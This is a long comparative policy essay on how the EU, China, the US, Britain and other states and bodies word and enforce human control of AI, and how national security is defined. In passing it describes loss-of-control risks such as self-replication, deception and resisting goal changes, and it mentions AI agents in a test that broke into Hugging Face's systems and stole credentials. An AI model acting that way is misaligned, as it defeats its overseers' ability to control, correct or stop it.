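A loan officer's power to override an AI system's decisions does not stop a model from copying itself to another computer. The EU addresses that danger separately, in rules that have applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had released a code of practice that CSET describes as a voluntary tool for complying with those rules. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", and not the systems that other firms build on them.

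Developers who sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* must assess at least four risks, which a public wiki's entry on the code lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The Tsinghua glossary defines 失控 much more broadly, to include ordinary malfunctions.

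The developer tests for each risk, decides whether its level is acceptable, and if not, adds safeguards and repeats the process until it is. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that this will often require state-of-the-art methods. But each developer sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can challenge the reasoning, though the firm that wants to sell the model still makes the first judgement.

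The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. China's 2026 guidelines on agents have no equivalent. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less clear how far the law covers a developer's internal experiments, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market.

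### A credit scorer in Frankfurt and in Shanghai

Suppose a woman asks a bank in Frankfurt for a €20,000 loan. The bank's AI system gives her a low score and the bank refuses. The same thing happens to a customer in Shanghai.

Once the AI Act's rules apply, the bank in Frankfurt will have to appoint an overseer who can overrule the scorer. Until then, the customer depends on other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. When a bank is allowed to automate such a decision because a contract requires it or the customer has consented, she can give her own view, contest the result and insist that a person step in.

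The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling makes it harder for a bank to argue that a refusal was not fully automated because an employee signed it. A revised directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more direct right to a human review of an automated assessment.

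She can also ask for reasons under the European Commission's *Article 86*, which lets someone seriously harmed by a high-risk system's output demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the 2026 delay covers the chapter sections that define and regulate high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may formally have applied since August 2026, but a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

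Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the research group AlgoSoc argues that it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR's version. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, wants explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). A letter telling someone that "several factors" lowered their score would not meet that standard. The GDPR itself may change. Amendments were still before legislators on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

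Two authorities could punish the Frankfurt bank. The data protection commissioner of Hesse, Frankfurt's state, can fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million for violating the woman's GDPR rights. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the Act makes each country's financial supervisor, BaFin in Germany, responsible for policing banks' high-risk systems. The maximum fine for breaching the oversight duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, as myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight* notes.

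In Shanghai, the chatbot rules do not apply because the bank does not offer the scorer to the public. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, if an automated decision significantly affects the customer, she can demand an explanation and refuse a decision that the bank made by automated means alone. She has had this right for five years, and in practice a refusal should bring in a person, much as in Frankfurt.

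China's 2020 rules on online lending also require commercial banks to supplement automatic approval with human review, in which a person can overrule the scoring software, and to specify what triggers that review. The rules mainly address the bank's own credit risk, so a careful bank might send doubtful approvals to a person and let the software handle refusals. That would protect the bank's money but do little for rejected applicants.

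Chinese authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for a grave breach of the privacy law. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates enforcement, and the financial regulator supervises the bank. The customer can also sue if the bank rejects her request.

The two women have similar rights on paper. The main difference is who judges a complaint. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be fully independent, and the Frankfurt customer's case could reach the Court of Justice, as the SCHUFA case did. China's Cyberspace Administration and courts both answer to the Communist Party leadership. If the bank is state-owned, its owner and its regulator have the same superiors. That may not matter in a dispute over a wrong salary figure, but it would if the customer's score had fallen because of something she had written about an official.

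### From "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to "super intelligence"

American customers who are refused a loan can also demand specific reasons, under a 1970s law on equal credit opportunity that was not written for AI. Federal AI policy has moved away from imposing duties on private companies. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which the note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* summarises as concerning "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

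Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "onerous regulations", but it also recommended a government research programme on ways of controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. The plan also told officials to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. In the same month, Trump issued an order barring federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases". American officials were therefore also concerned with what models say, though the order, unlike China's chatbot rules, restricts only what the government buys.

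In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In its opening section, he credits American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order's first tasks are to protect government networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Developers can give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but the order gives officials no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finished its framework for testing these models in August but had not published it by 10 September.

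On 29 September Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition stayed the same, though the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new one for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). A federal document on "super intelligence" may therefore concern a spam filter, while AI researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people.

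State law is stricter than federal policy. Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, noted that California's Senate Bill 53, like the European code, requires developers to assess and mitigate loss of control. The catastrophic risks the law covers include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Trump signed an order in December 2025 against what his administration sees as a costly patchwork of such state laws.

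### The two renamed institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the two institutes tested some models together before release. Both governments have since removed the word "safety" from their institute's name.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute also continued to work on loss of control, and within months it had published tests of whether models can copy themselves and opened a £15 million fund for alignment research. The change therefore narrowed its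 work on harms to individuals, such as unfair treatment by a credit scorer, more than its work on loss of control. The institute relies on developers' cooperation to examine their models before release.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was accusing his government's previous leaders of something close to overstretching national security, a year before Xi's speech.

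Lutnick kept national security as a reason for testing. The centre was to study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI, which is close to what the Cyberspace Administration wanted to know about Nvidia's chips. Loss of control is not on the list. FedScoop judged the centre's main role "more or less the same" as before, which was fair for its testing of American models, but its attention to Chinese models was new. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered their vulnerability to hijacking and their repetition of Communist Party narratives.

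By November 2026 the centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Former officials said that its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited an earlier report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect it to gain influence and money. Outsiders can't tell which is happening because the centre no longer publishes its results.

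A Chinese translator could use 安全 in both the old and the new British names, so a Chinese reader might not notice the change.

### How the official texts compare

The table applies the four questions about control to the main texts. The American and British rows describe national policy on the most capable models and leave out California's law and military AI.

| Text or policy | Who has control | What they control | Against which danger | Who enforces it |
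|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 (from December 2027) | A trained person at the firm using the system | One high-risk system and its output | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | National authorities |
| EU, code of practice | The developer | A highly capable general-purpose model | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | The Commission, through the law behind the code |
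| US, federal policy | The developer | Models with dangerous abilities | Mainly cyberattacks, weapons and foreign influence | No agency; testing is voluntary |
| Britain, AI Security Institute | The developer, with advice from the institute | Frontier models | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of control | No agency; testing relies on cooperation |
| China, rules for public chatbots | The provider, subject to official approval | What the model tells the public | Political, discriminatory, commercial and personal harms | The Cyberspace Administration |
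| China, norms and guidelines on human control | "Humans", or users of an agent | AI systems and agents | Misuse, faults, loss of control | Mostly nobody; recalls possible in sensitive sectors |
| China, privacy law | The person affected | An automated decision | Opaque or unfair treatment | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |

The common claim that Western oversight protects individuals while Chinese control protects the state is more accurate if it is limited to Europe, and to courts and regulators that can rule against the government. China's chatbot rules support the claim because they emphasise socialist values, and so does Article 14, because every danger it lists is a danger to people. But China's privacy law gives a borrower much of the same protection as the GDPR, and the EU exempts national security systems altogether and allows police to skip its two-person check.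 The United States fits the claim least. Its federal testing programme deals almost entirely with threats to national security and offers no help to a person whom an AI system has treated unfairly.

The texts largely agree on the mechanics of control. China's 2021 norms and Article 14 both provide for rejecting a system's output and shutting the system down. The European code and China's Framework 2.0 both list self-replication and the pursuit of power as risks. There is also some agreement about automation bias, which Wen Ping's essay in *Qiushi* warned against in different words.

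The governments share similar wording but differ in their power to make developers comply. An AI company could satisfy the shared wording everywhere with one well-designed stop button. To sell its best model in the EU, it would also have to assess the risk of losing control of the model, and could be fined if it did not. In China, it would need approval for a public chatbot but would face no fixed penalty if its agents escaped. US and British officials would ask to test the model, but the company could decline.

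## How other states and international bodies word the principle

Vietnam has one of the broadest legal requirements for human control of AI. A basic principle of its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, requires people to keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene in all their decisions and actions. Taken literally, this applies to spam filters as well as credit scoring systems. Most other governments that regulate the subject ask for "oversight" or "supervision", and some ask for it only where a system could do serious harm. International bodies need wording that dozens of governments can accept, and they have mostly replaced Xi's two phrases with milder ones.

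### Five national versions

| Country | Text | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law, in force March 2026 | People keep control and can intervene in every decision | Binding; existing systems in finance, health and education have until September 2027 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | People manage and supervise "high-impact" AI | Binding; the government has put off fines for at least a year |
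| Kazakhstan | AI law, in force January 2026 | "Accountability and controllability" | Binding, as a general principle |
| Russia | Code of ethics, 2021 | Comprehensive human supervision of AI systems | Voluntary |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Human-centred design and human oversight | Voluntary |

South Korea's version is narrower than Vietnam's but easier to apply, because the Act names the fields that count as high-impact, including loan screening. The supervision duty took effect almost two years before Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is due to apply to credit scorers. The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a company that neglects supervision can be fined only after ignoring an order to fix the problem.

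In the Russian text of Kazakhstan's law, the word for controllability is подконтрольность, roughly "being under someone's control". Like the Chinese 可控, it doesn't specify who has control, so a developer could reasonably ask whether the principle requires an off switch, a file that inspectors can read, or both.

India's guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI, but one of their principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and they recommend against a new AI law for now. An Indian company that gave its agents no human supervisor would go against official advice but would not break any rule specific to AI.

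The wording of these texts does not suggest that China was their main source. Vietnam's law adds that AI must not replace human authority and responsibility. This is very close to the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which holds that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". All 193 members at the time adopted it, including China and Vietnam (the United States had left the agency). Vietnam's law also sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does.

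### Control by a person and control by a state

In Russia, a voluntary code covers human supervision of AI. The national AI strategy, which the president revised in February 2024, instead makes "technological sovereignty" a principle, meaning that Russia should reach the necessary level of independence in AI, partly by preferring domestic technology. This is close to the Chinese idea of "independent and controllable" technology and has little to do with whether anyone can stop a system that goes wrong.

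Suppose a hospital in Laos uses an AI model to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The model runs in a foreign data centre, but every nurse can overrule it and the head doctor can switch it off. People at the hospital have control in the sense of Article 14, but the Lao state has very little, because the foreign supplier or its government could end the service at any time.

If Laos then buys its own computers and has its own engineers train a replacement, the state gains control over the supply, but the nurses may lose control over the software if the new version has no override. A government can therefore become fully sovereign in AI while making the systems its citizens deal with harder to control.

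Officials and scholars often combine the two kinds of control. In an article on the rise of "sovereign AI" in the Global South, Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai describe sovereign AI as state-led governance. The state balances industrial growth against security risks at home and seeks strategic autonomy and influence abroad. They argue that states must take charge of AI's technical safety because AI changes fast and is hard to control.

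That is a fair argument for regulation, since a ministry with no expertise can't judge a supplier's claims. It is a weaker argument for ownership, because a Brazilian or Indonesian model would have the same technical faults as a foreign one of similar design, and possibly more if its makers had less money for testing. Ownership does help with the danger of being cut off.

The Chinese texts on sovereignty also restrict China's own companies, at least on paper. The 2023 Initiative asks anyone who supplies AI to another country to respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. Vietnam, for example, could cite that clause against a Chinese chatbot as easily as an American one.

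### Two UN resolutions on civilian AI

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on civilian AI in 2024. The United States led the 21 March resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China led the 1 July resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. Each country supported the other's text, and both passed without a vote.

The American resolution contains the closest wording to human control. It encourages states to promote human oversight, for example by reviewing automated decisions, offering a human alternative where appropriate, and giving redress to people harmed by a decision. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This passage is relevant to problems such as a rejected loan application, but much less so to agents that escape from a test, because the resolution does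 not deal with models that resist shutdown or copy themselves.

The Chinese resolution is mainly about access. It calls for training, technical help, shared knowledge and an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The last phrase is the closest it comes to the complaint about overstretching national security, since a country that cannot buy chips might well call its treatment discriminatory. But the resolution contains no accusation that anyone has misused national security, and the United States probably would not have supported it if it had. It also does not make human control a separate demand.

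Both resolutions leave out military AI, which the Assembly took up in a separate resolution in December 2024, so they don't cover any version of the artillery drone. They also leave out the dispute over chips, so a government could vote for both and still refuse an export licence.

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broader UN agreement on technology, and promised to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems. The UN-wide wording of the principle is therefore "oversight", which is weaker than "control" because a person can oversee a system without being able to stop it. Another advantage of the word was that European and American negotiators already knew it.

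The American position has hardened since. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He was objecting to control over governments and their companies. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that at a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good.

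### The Action Plan of 2025

China had more freedom over the wording of the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it published as host of the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. Most of the plan's 13 points are about development: data centres, clean power, shared data, open-source software, and AI in hospitals, schools and farming. It calls for the countries that lead in AI to set up joint laboratories and train people from poorer countries.

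The point on safety calls for risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, shared information about threats, and ways to trace misuse. Elsewhere, the plan proposes platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. That could spare a small state from testing every foreign model itself, but only if it trusted the country that did the testing.

The 2025 plan mentions controllability twice but does not demand that AI stay under human control. The phrase about human control was in the 2023 Initiative and in Xi's 2026 speech, so Chinese officials had not given it up. Its absence from the plan shows that they did not treat it as compulsory even in their own text.

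The plan published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also omits the charge of overstretching national security. It instead calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and allow "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The word "non-sensitive" implies that a state may hold back technology that is too sensitive to share freely, which leaves the questions of which technology that is and who decides. An American official could defend the chip controls on the same grounds.

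### BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The statement centres on digital sovereignty and the right to development, and it supports control by states by affirming each country's right to make its own AI rules.

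In their general declaration at the same summit, the leaders criticised "protectionism under the guise of environmental objectives". This shows that BRICS governments are willing to accuse others of using a respectable aim as a pretext, which is the core of the charge about overstretching. But the pretext they named was the environment, and India and Brazil have their own reasons to complain about the European carbon rules that exporters face. They have less reason to take China's side over chips, and India also restricts Chinese technology on security grounds.

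The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a security and economic group that includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and most of Central Asia. In a statement on AI, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, its leaders call for cooperation "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", for "safe and responsible AI", and for a balance between development and security. The balance is a familiar Chinese formula, which Xi repeated in Shanghai in 2026. The leaders also want "reciprocity" in global AI governance, which could mean that countries should open their technology to those that do the same.

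Xi objects to countries that place their own security above that of others. SCO members had already made this argument about missile defence in their New Delhi Declaration of 2023, which called it unacceptable for a state to ensure its own security at the expense of others. Xi applies it to AI. He also complains that states stretch the concept of security too far, which is harder for the group to adopt because several of its members define national security very broadly themselves.

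### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious attempt to build an institution around its views is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), ten of the signatories were African and twelve Asian, and the rest included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* (2026) lists Indonesia and South Africa among the signatories.

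Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Vietnam, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Xi had announced the organisation's creation at the Shanghai conference, and by 9 November it had 38 founding members, according to Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun. He said China was the first to ratify the agreement, so the other 37 still had to do so.

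The official summaries of the agreement contain neither of Xi's phrases. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a "people-centered principle" and the aim of developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists more practical aims in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The new organisation is to harmonise technical standards, make AI products work together, support open-source software and promote "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, which is nearly the American wording of 2024.

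Chinese diplomats got some of their own language into the agreement. "Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" is a stock phrase from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The diplomats could presumably have asked for "always under human control" as well. Perhaps they thought the phrase would worry governments that want AI quickly and have few people to supervise it.

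Xinhua's report on the organisation's plans supports that guess. According to the report, membership will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on its AI development. The priorities are training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for the UN. Harmonised standards might one day include a test of whether people can stop an AI system. For now, a member could release unsupervised agents without breaching any commitment in those summaries.

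### APEC

Chinese wording is harder to get adopted in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), because APEC works by consensus and the United States is a member. Taiwan is also a member, so APEC calls its members economies rather than states, and language about national sovereignty fits badly there.

In 2025 APEC leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, whose text opens with innovation, productivity, competitiveness and growth. China chaired APEC in 2026, and in July ministers, officials and business leaders met at a forum in Chengdu to discuss AI that is "secure, responsible and inclusive" (APEC, 2026). The day before, the digital and AI ministers had adopted the Chengdu Statement. Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) presents the statement as a framework for using the technology to "empower the Asia-Pacific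 community".

Two days before the APEC leaders met in Shenzhen, Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meeting, announced an important consensus on AI. He said it focused on safe deployment and responsible application, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). On 19 November the leaders adopted a general Shenzhen Outlook and a separate statement on harnessing digital and emerging technologies "for Employment and Prosperity", according to the title in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026).

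Xi used the stronger phrase about human control in his meeting with Trump that same day, but only as his own view. "Responsible" is easier to agree on because officials can take it to mean different things, such as companies looking after their own products in Washington or obeying the regulator in Beijing.

### Fear of exclusion or Chinese diplomacy

Smaller states also have good reason to worry about access to AI. The American framework of January 2025 would have capped purchases of advanced chips by most of the world, including Vietnam, Brazil and India, none of them an enemy of the United States. Washington dropped the framework within months, but a minister planning a data centre would remember that such caps are possible. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains with chosen allies and partners. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*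 (Ng and Chan, 2026) lists Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India among the signatories, and quotes a consultant, George Chen, who sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

Zhang and Chen also trace the interest in sovereign AI to problems in the countries themselves: gaps in technology, security risks, structural inequality and little say in making the rules. They use Brazil and Indonesia as cases. Their article is not neutral, since it calls China a natural member of the Global South and recommends that China unite these countries. But the problems are real, and Brazil's government can recognize its lack of chips without China pointing it out.

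The argument that China has influence rests mostly on what it offers other countries. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years, and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. An Asian diplomat, quoted in a Reuters report cited by TNW, said that China was making inroads in Southeast Asia through such help and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". China also proposed WAICO, hosts it and shaped its language. Whatever the text contained, joining was an easy choice for Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran, which are all under American sanctions.

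Texts that governments wrote when China was not the host help separate the two explanations. Vietnam's and Kazakhstan's lawmakers passed their AI laws in late 2025, months before either country signed the WAICO agreement, and Vietnam's wording on human control is closer to UNESCO's than to anything in the agreement's summaries. BRICS leaders used strong language on sovereignty when Brazil held the chair. This suggests that Chinese diplomacy had little to do with the human-control clauses, and that other governments were already receptive to its complaint about access.

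Joining WAICO doesn't show that a state shares China's view of national security, because the organisation offers training and contacts, lets members keep their other partners and, going by the summaries, asks for almost nothing in return. Serbia, for example, is a candidate to join the EU and would have to apply the AI Act if it became a member. The members' commitment will be easier to judge once WAICO asks them to make a sacrifice, such as adopting a Chinese technical standard that their American suppliers do not meet.

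## What counts as national security

A narrow definition of national security covers protection against armed attack, espionage and sabotage. A broad one also includes economic strength, technological leadership and domestic order. A government can justify refusing AI chips to a rival's missile laboratory under the narrow definition, but it needs the broad one to justify refusing them to the rival's online shops to keep its own companies ahead. Xi did not say which definition he meant when he accused states of overstretching the concept, but Chinese law uses a very broad one.

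### China's definition

China's previous law on the subject focused mainly on counterespionage, according to China-US Focus' *New Law Provides Legal Guarantee for China's Peaceful Rise* (2015). The legislature repealed it in November 2014 and passed the current National Security Law the following July. Under Article 2, in DigiChina's translation, the country is secure when the following are "not in danger or under internal or external threat":

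- the regime, and the country's sovereignty, unity and territory
- the people's welfare
- the sustained development of the economy and society
- "other major State interests"

The definition lists the regime first, so a peaceful campaign to end one-party rule threatens national security under it, even if no foreign government supports the campaign. The last item on the list has no obvious limit. The Chinese text moderates the article with the word 相对 ("relatively"), which DigiChina's version leaves out. In the Hong Kong government's translation, the country only has to be "relatively free from danger". Without that word, officials could use Article 2 to justify almost any precaution, since no country is ever free of all danger.

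Later articles extend national security to finance, energy, food, culture, religion, the environment, the seabed and outer space. Article 34 lets the state add tasks as its needs change.

The law also adopts comprehensive national security, the doctrine that Xi introduced in 2014. In early 2022 the party sent its committees a 150-page manual on it. The introduction to the Center for Strategic Translation's translation of one chapter, *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, explains that officials must treat threats to China's economy, political system and ideology as seriously as military ones. The manual describes "strangleholds" in supply chains, where foreign powers can cut off Chinese firms, as the Achilles' heel of the economy. It says China should become more self-sufficient while continuing to trade.

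The translation's editors noticed that the party had found new security reasons for policies it already had. Xi once promoted scientific innovation as a way to grow the economy and clean up the environment, but the manual calls it a "matter of our survival". The party used to justify reducing inequality on grounds of fairness and now also presents it as a safeguard against political polarisation. The editors could not tell whether party leaders believed these reasons or used them to push reluctant officials to act. In both cases the stated reason changed much more than the policy did, so a security label alone is poor evidence that a danger exists.

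### The American concept

The National Security Act of 1947 reorganised America's armed forces and intelligence services without defining national security. Congress has since tied the term to the economy. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and requires officials to consider the close link between security and the nation's economic welfare. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for today's chip controls, Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Under American law, a technological lead is therefore part of national security whether or not the military uses it.

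Administrations of both parties have held that "economic security is national security". *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) quotes this statement from the Trump administration's 2017 strategy and the Biden administration's 2021 guidance. Biden's full strategy, published in 2022, placed climate change, food insecurity and communicable diseases "at the very core" of national and international security.

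The growth is clearest in the work of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that can block foreign takeovers. Between 1998 and about 2009, it opened in-depth reviews of 37 of the more than 1,800 deals that companies reported to it. It now reviews hundreds a year, and in 2018 Congress widened its powers to cover some investments that give the buyer no control. In 2022 the president ordered it to consider technological leadership and supply-chain resilience, according to Financier Worldwide's *What national security review can learn from merger control*.

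Economic rivalry was a concern for CFIUS from the start. The first deal it examined, in 1987, was the sale of a Silicon Valley chipmaker to Fujitsu of Japan, an American ally. The Reagan administration worried that Japan's chip industry would hold back American computing and robotics.

Defense One's *How 'National Security' Took Over America* (2019) lists both imported cars and the dating app Grindr among the things that American officials had called security threats. Grindr fits the narrow definition better, even though it sounds like the less serious example. A Chinese company owned 60% of the app, and officials reportedly feared that the Chinese government could access the private messages and other personal data of American government employees. A spy could use such data for blackmail.

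### Overstretching a broad concept

If overstretching national security means extending it beyond armed attack, espionage and sabotage, then China's law does so as much as America's, and Chinese officials have little basis for complaint. The charge makes more sense as an objection to how a state uses the concept, however broadly the state defines it. A government that counts economic strength as part of national security may still exaggerate the harm that one shipment of chips would do. It may cite security when it mainly wants to help a domestic manufacturer. Or it may respond to a real danger in a way that harms other countries far more than necessary, which is close to Xi's complaint about states that place their own security above that of others.

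A Chinese official might add that the 2015 law mostly governs life inside China, whereas American export controls restrict people in other countries. That difference is real, but China's concept of national security also affects foreign companies, because Article 59 of the law provides for security reviews of foreign investment, key technologies and information technology products.

Chinese officials cannot consistently argue that technology and economic growth have nothing to do with national security. To criticize an American restriction convincingly, they have to show that the reasons for that particular restriction are weak. American critics of Chinese restrictions have to do the same.

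### How an issue becomes a security threat

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how people come to treat issues as matters of security, rather than which issues really are. They called this process securitization. Someone with authority, usually a political leader, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as the state or its way of life. This is only an attempt at securitization unless an audience accepts the claim. If it does, the leader can take exceptional measures that the audience would otherwise reject, such as secrecy, emergency powers or breaking an established rule.

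American chip controls fit this pattern fairly well. Officials told Congress, allied governments and the public that a rival with the best chips could gain a dangerous military advantage. Enough of that audience agreed for the government to stop companies from selling an ordinary commercial product. Congress also made the procedure exceptional by exempting export controls from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court.

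In China, voters cannot reject the party's claims about security, so its audience is officials, who can ignore those claims or act on them half-heartedly. This helps explain why the party needed a manual. Xi has therefore been persuading officials at home that technology is a matter of national survival while asking foreign governments to stop treating it as one. He may see no contradiction, since the foreign restrictions are part of the danger that the manual describes. But American officials can likewise cite China's drive for self-sufficiency as evidence for their own claims.

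One objection to the theory is that some threats are real before anyone names them. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems before the company knew it had a problem, and they stole credentials without anyone having to persuade an audience that they were a threat. Modern Diplomacy's *The Securitization of Everything* (2026) complains that the language of security has taken over nearly every field of policy, but grants that some of the threats are real. Buzan and his colleagues could reply that they never denied that dangers exist and wanted to explain what happens when leaders invoke them. That defence is fair, but it limits the theory's use. The theory can help a historian explain why Congress accepted chip controls, but it doesn't help an official reviewing a licence application decide whether the buyer is dangerous.

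### Why the list keeps growing

Heath's *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order* traces much of the growth in what counts as national security to the end of the Cold War. Defence agencies had lost the Soviet threat and wanted to keep their budgets, so they welcomed wider ideas of security. Campaigners found that the word "security" brought attention to their causes, and politicians on the left and right both used it. The Clinton administration promoted China's entry into the WTO as good for security, while American officials later used national security as a reason to keep technology away from China.

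Drezner (2024), in *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything*, describes how the foreign policy establishment adds new issues to the list of national security concerns and rarely removes old ones. He is more concerned about the harm to the United States than about unfairness to other countries. Officials who try to deal with everything may miss a genuine threat, and "if everything is defined as national security, nothing is a national security priority". Think Global Health noted that his examples of overextension include pandemics and HIV/AIDS. These examples also show how hard it would be to shorten the list by subject, since a pandemic can kill more people than a war.

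Heath argues that sincere security claims are a bigger problem for trade law than pretexts. A court can reject an obvious pretext, but many new security claims are honest attempts to deal with unfamiliar risks, such as cyberattacks, and judges have no settled standard for reviewing them. Claims about AI are often of this kind. There is little past experience to support or refute an official's fear that a rival's future models will transform warfare, so asking for the official's reasons is more useful than alleging bad faith.

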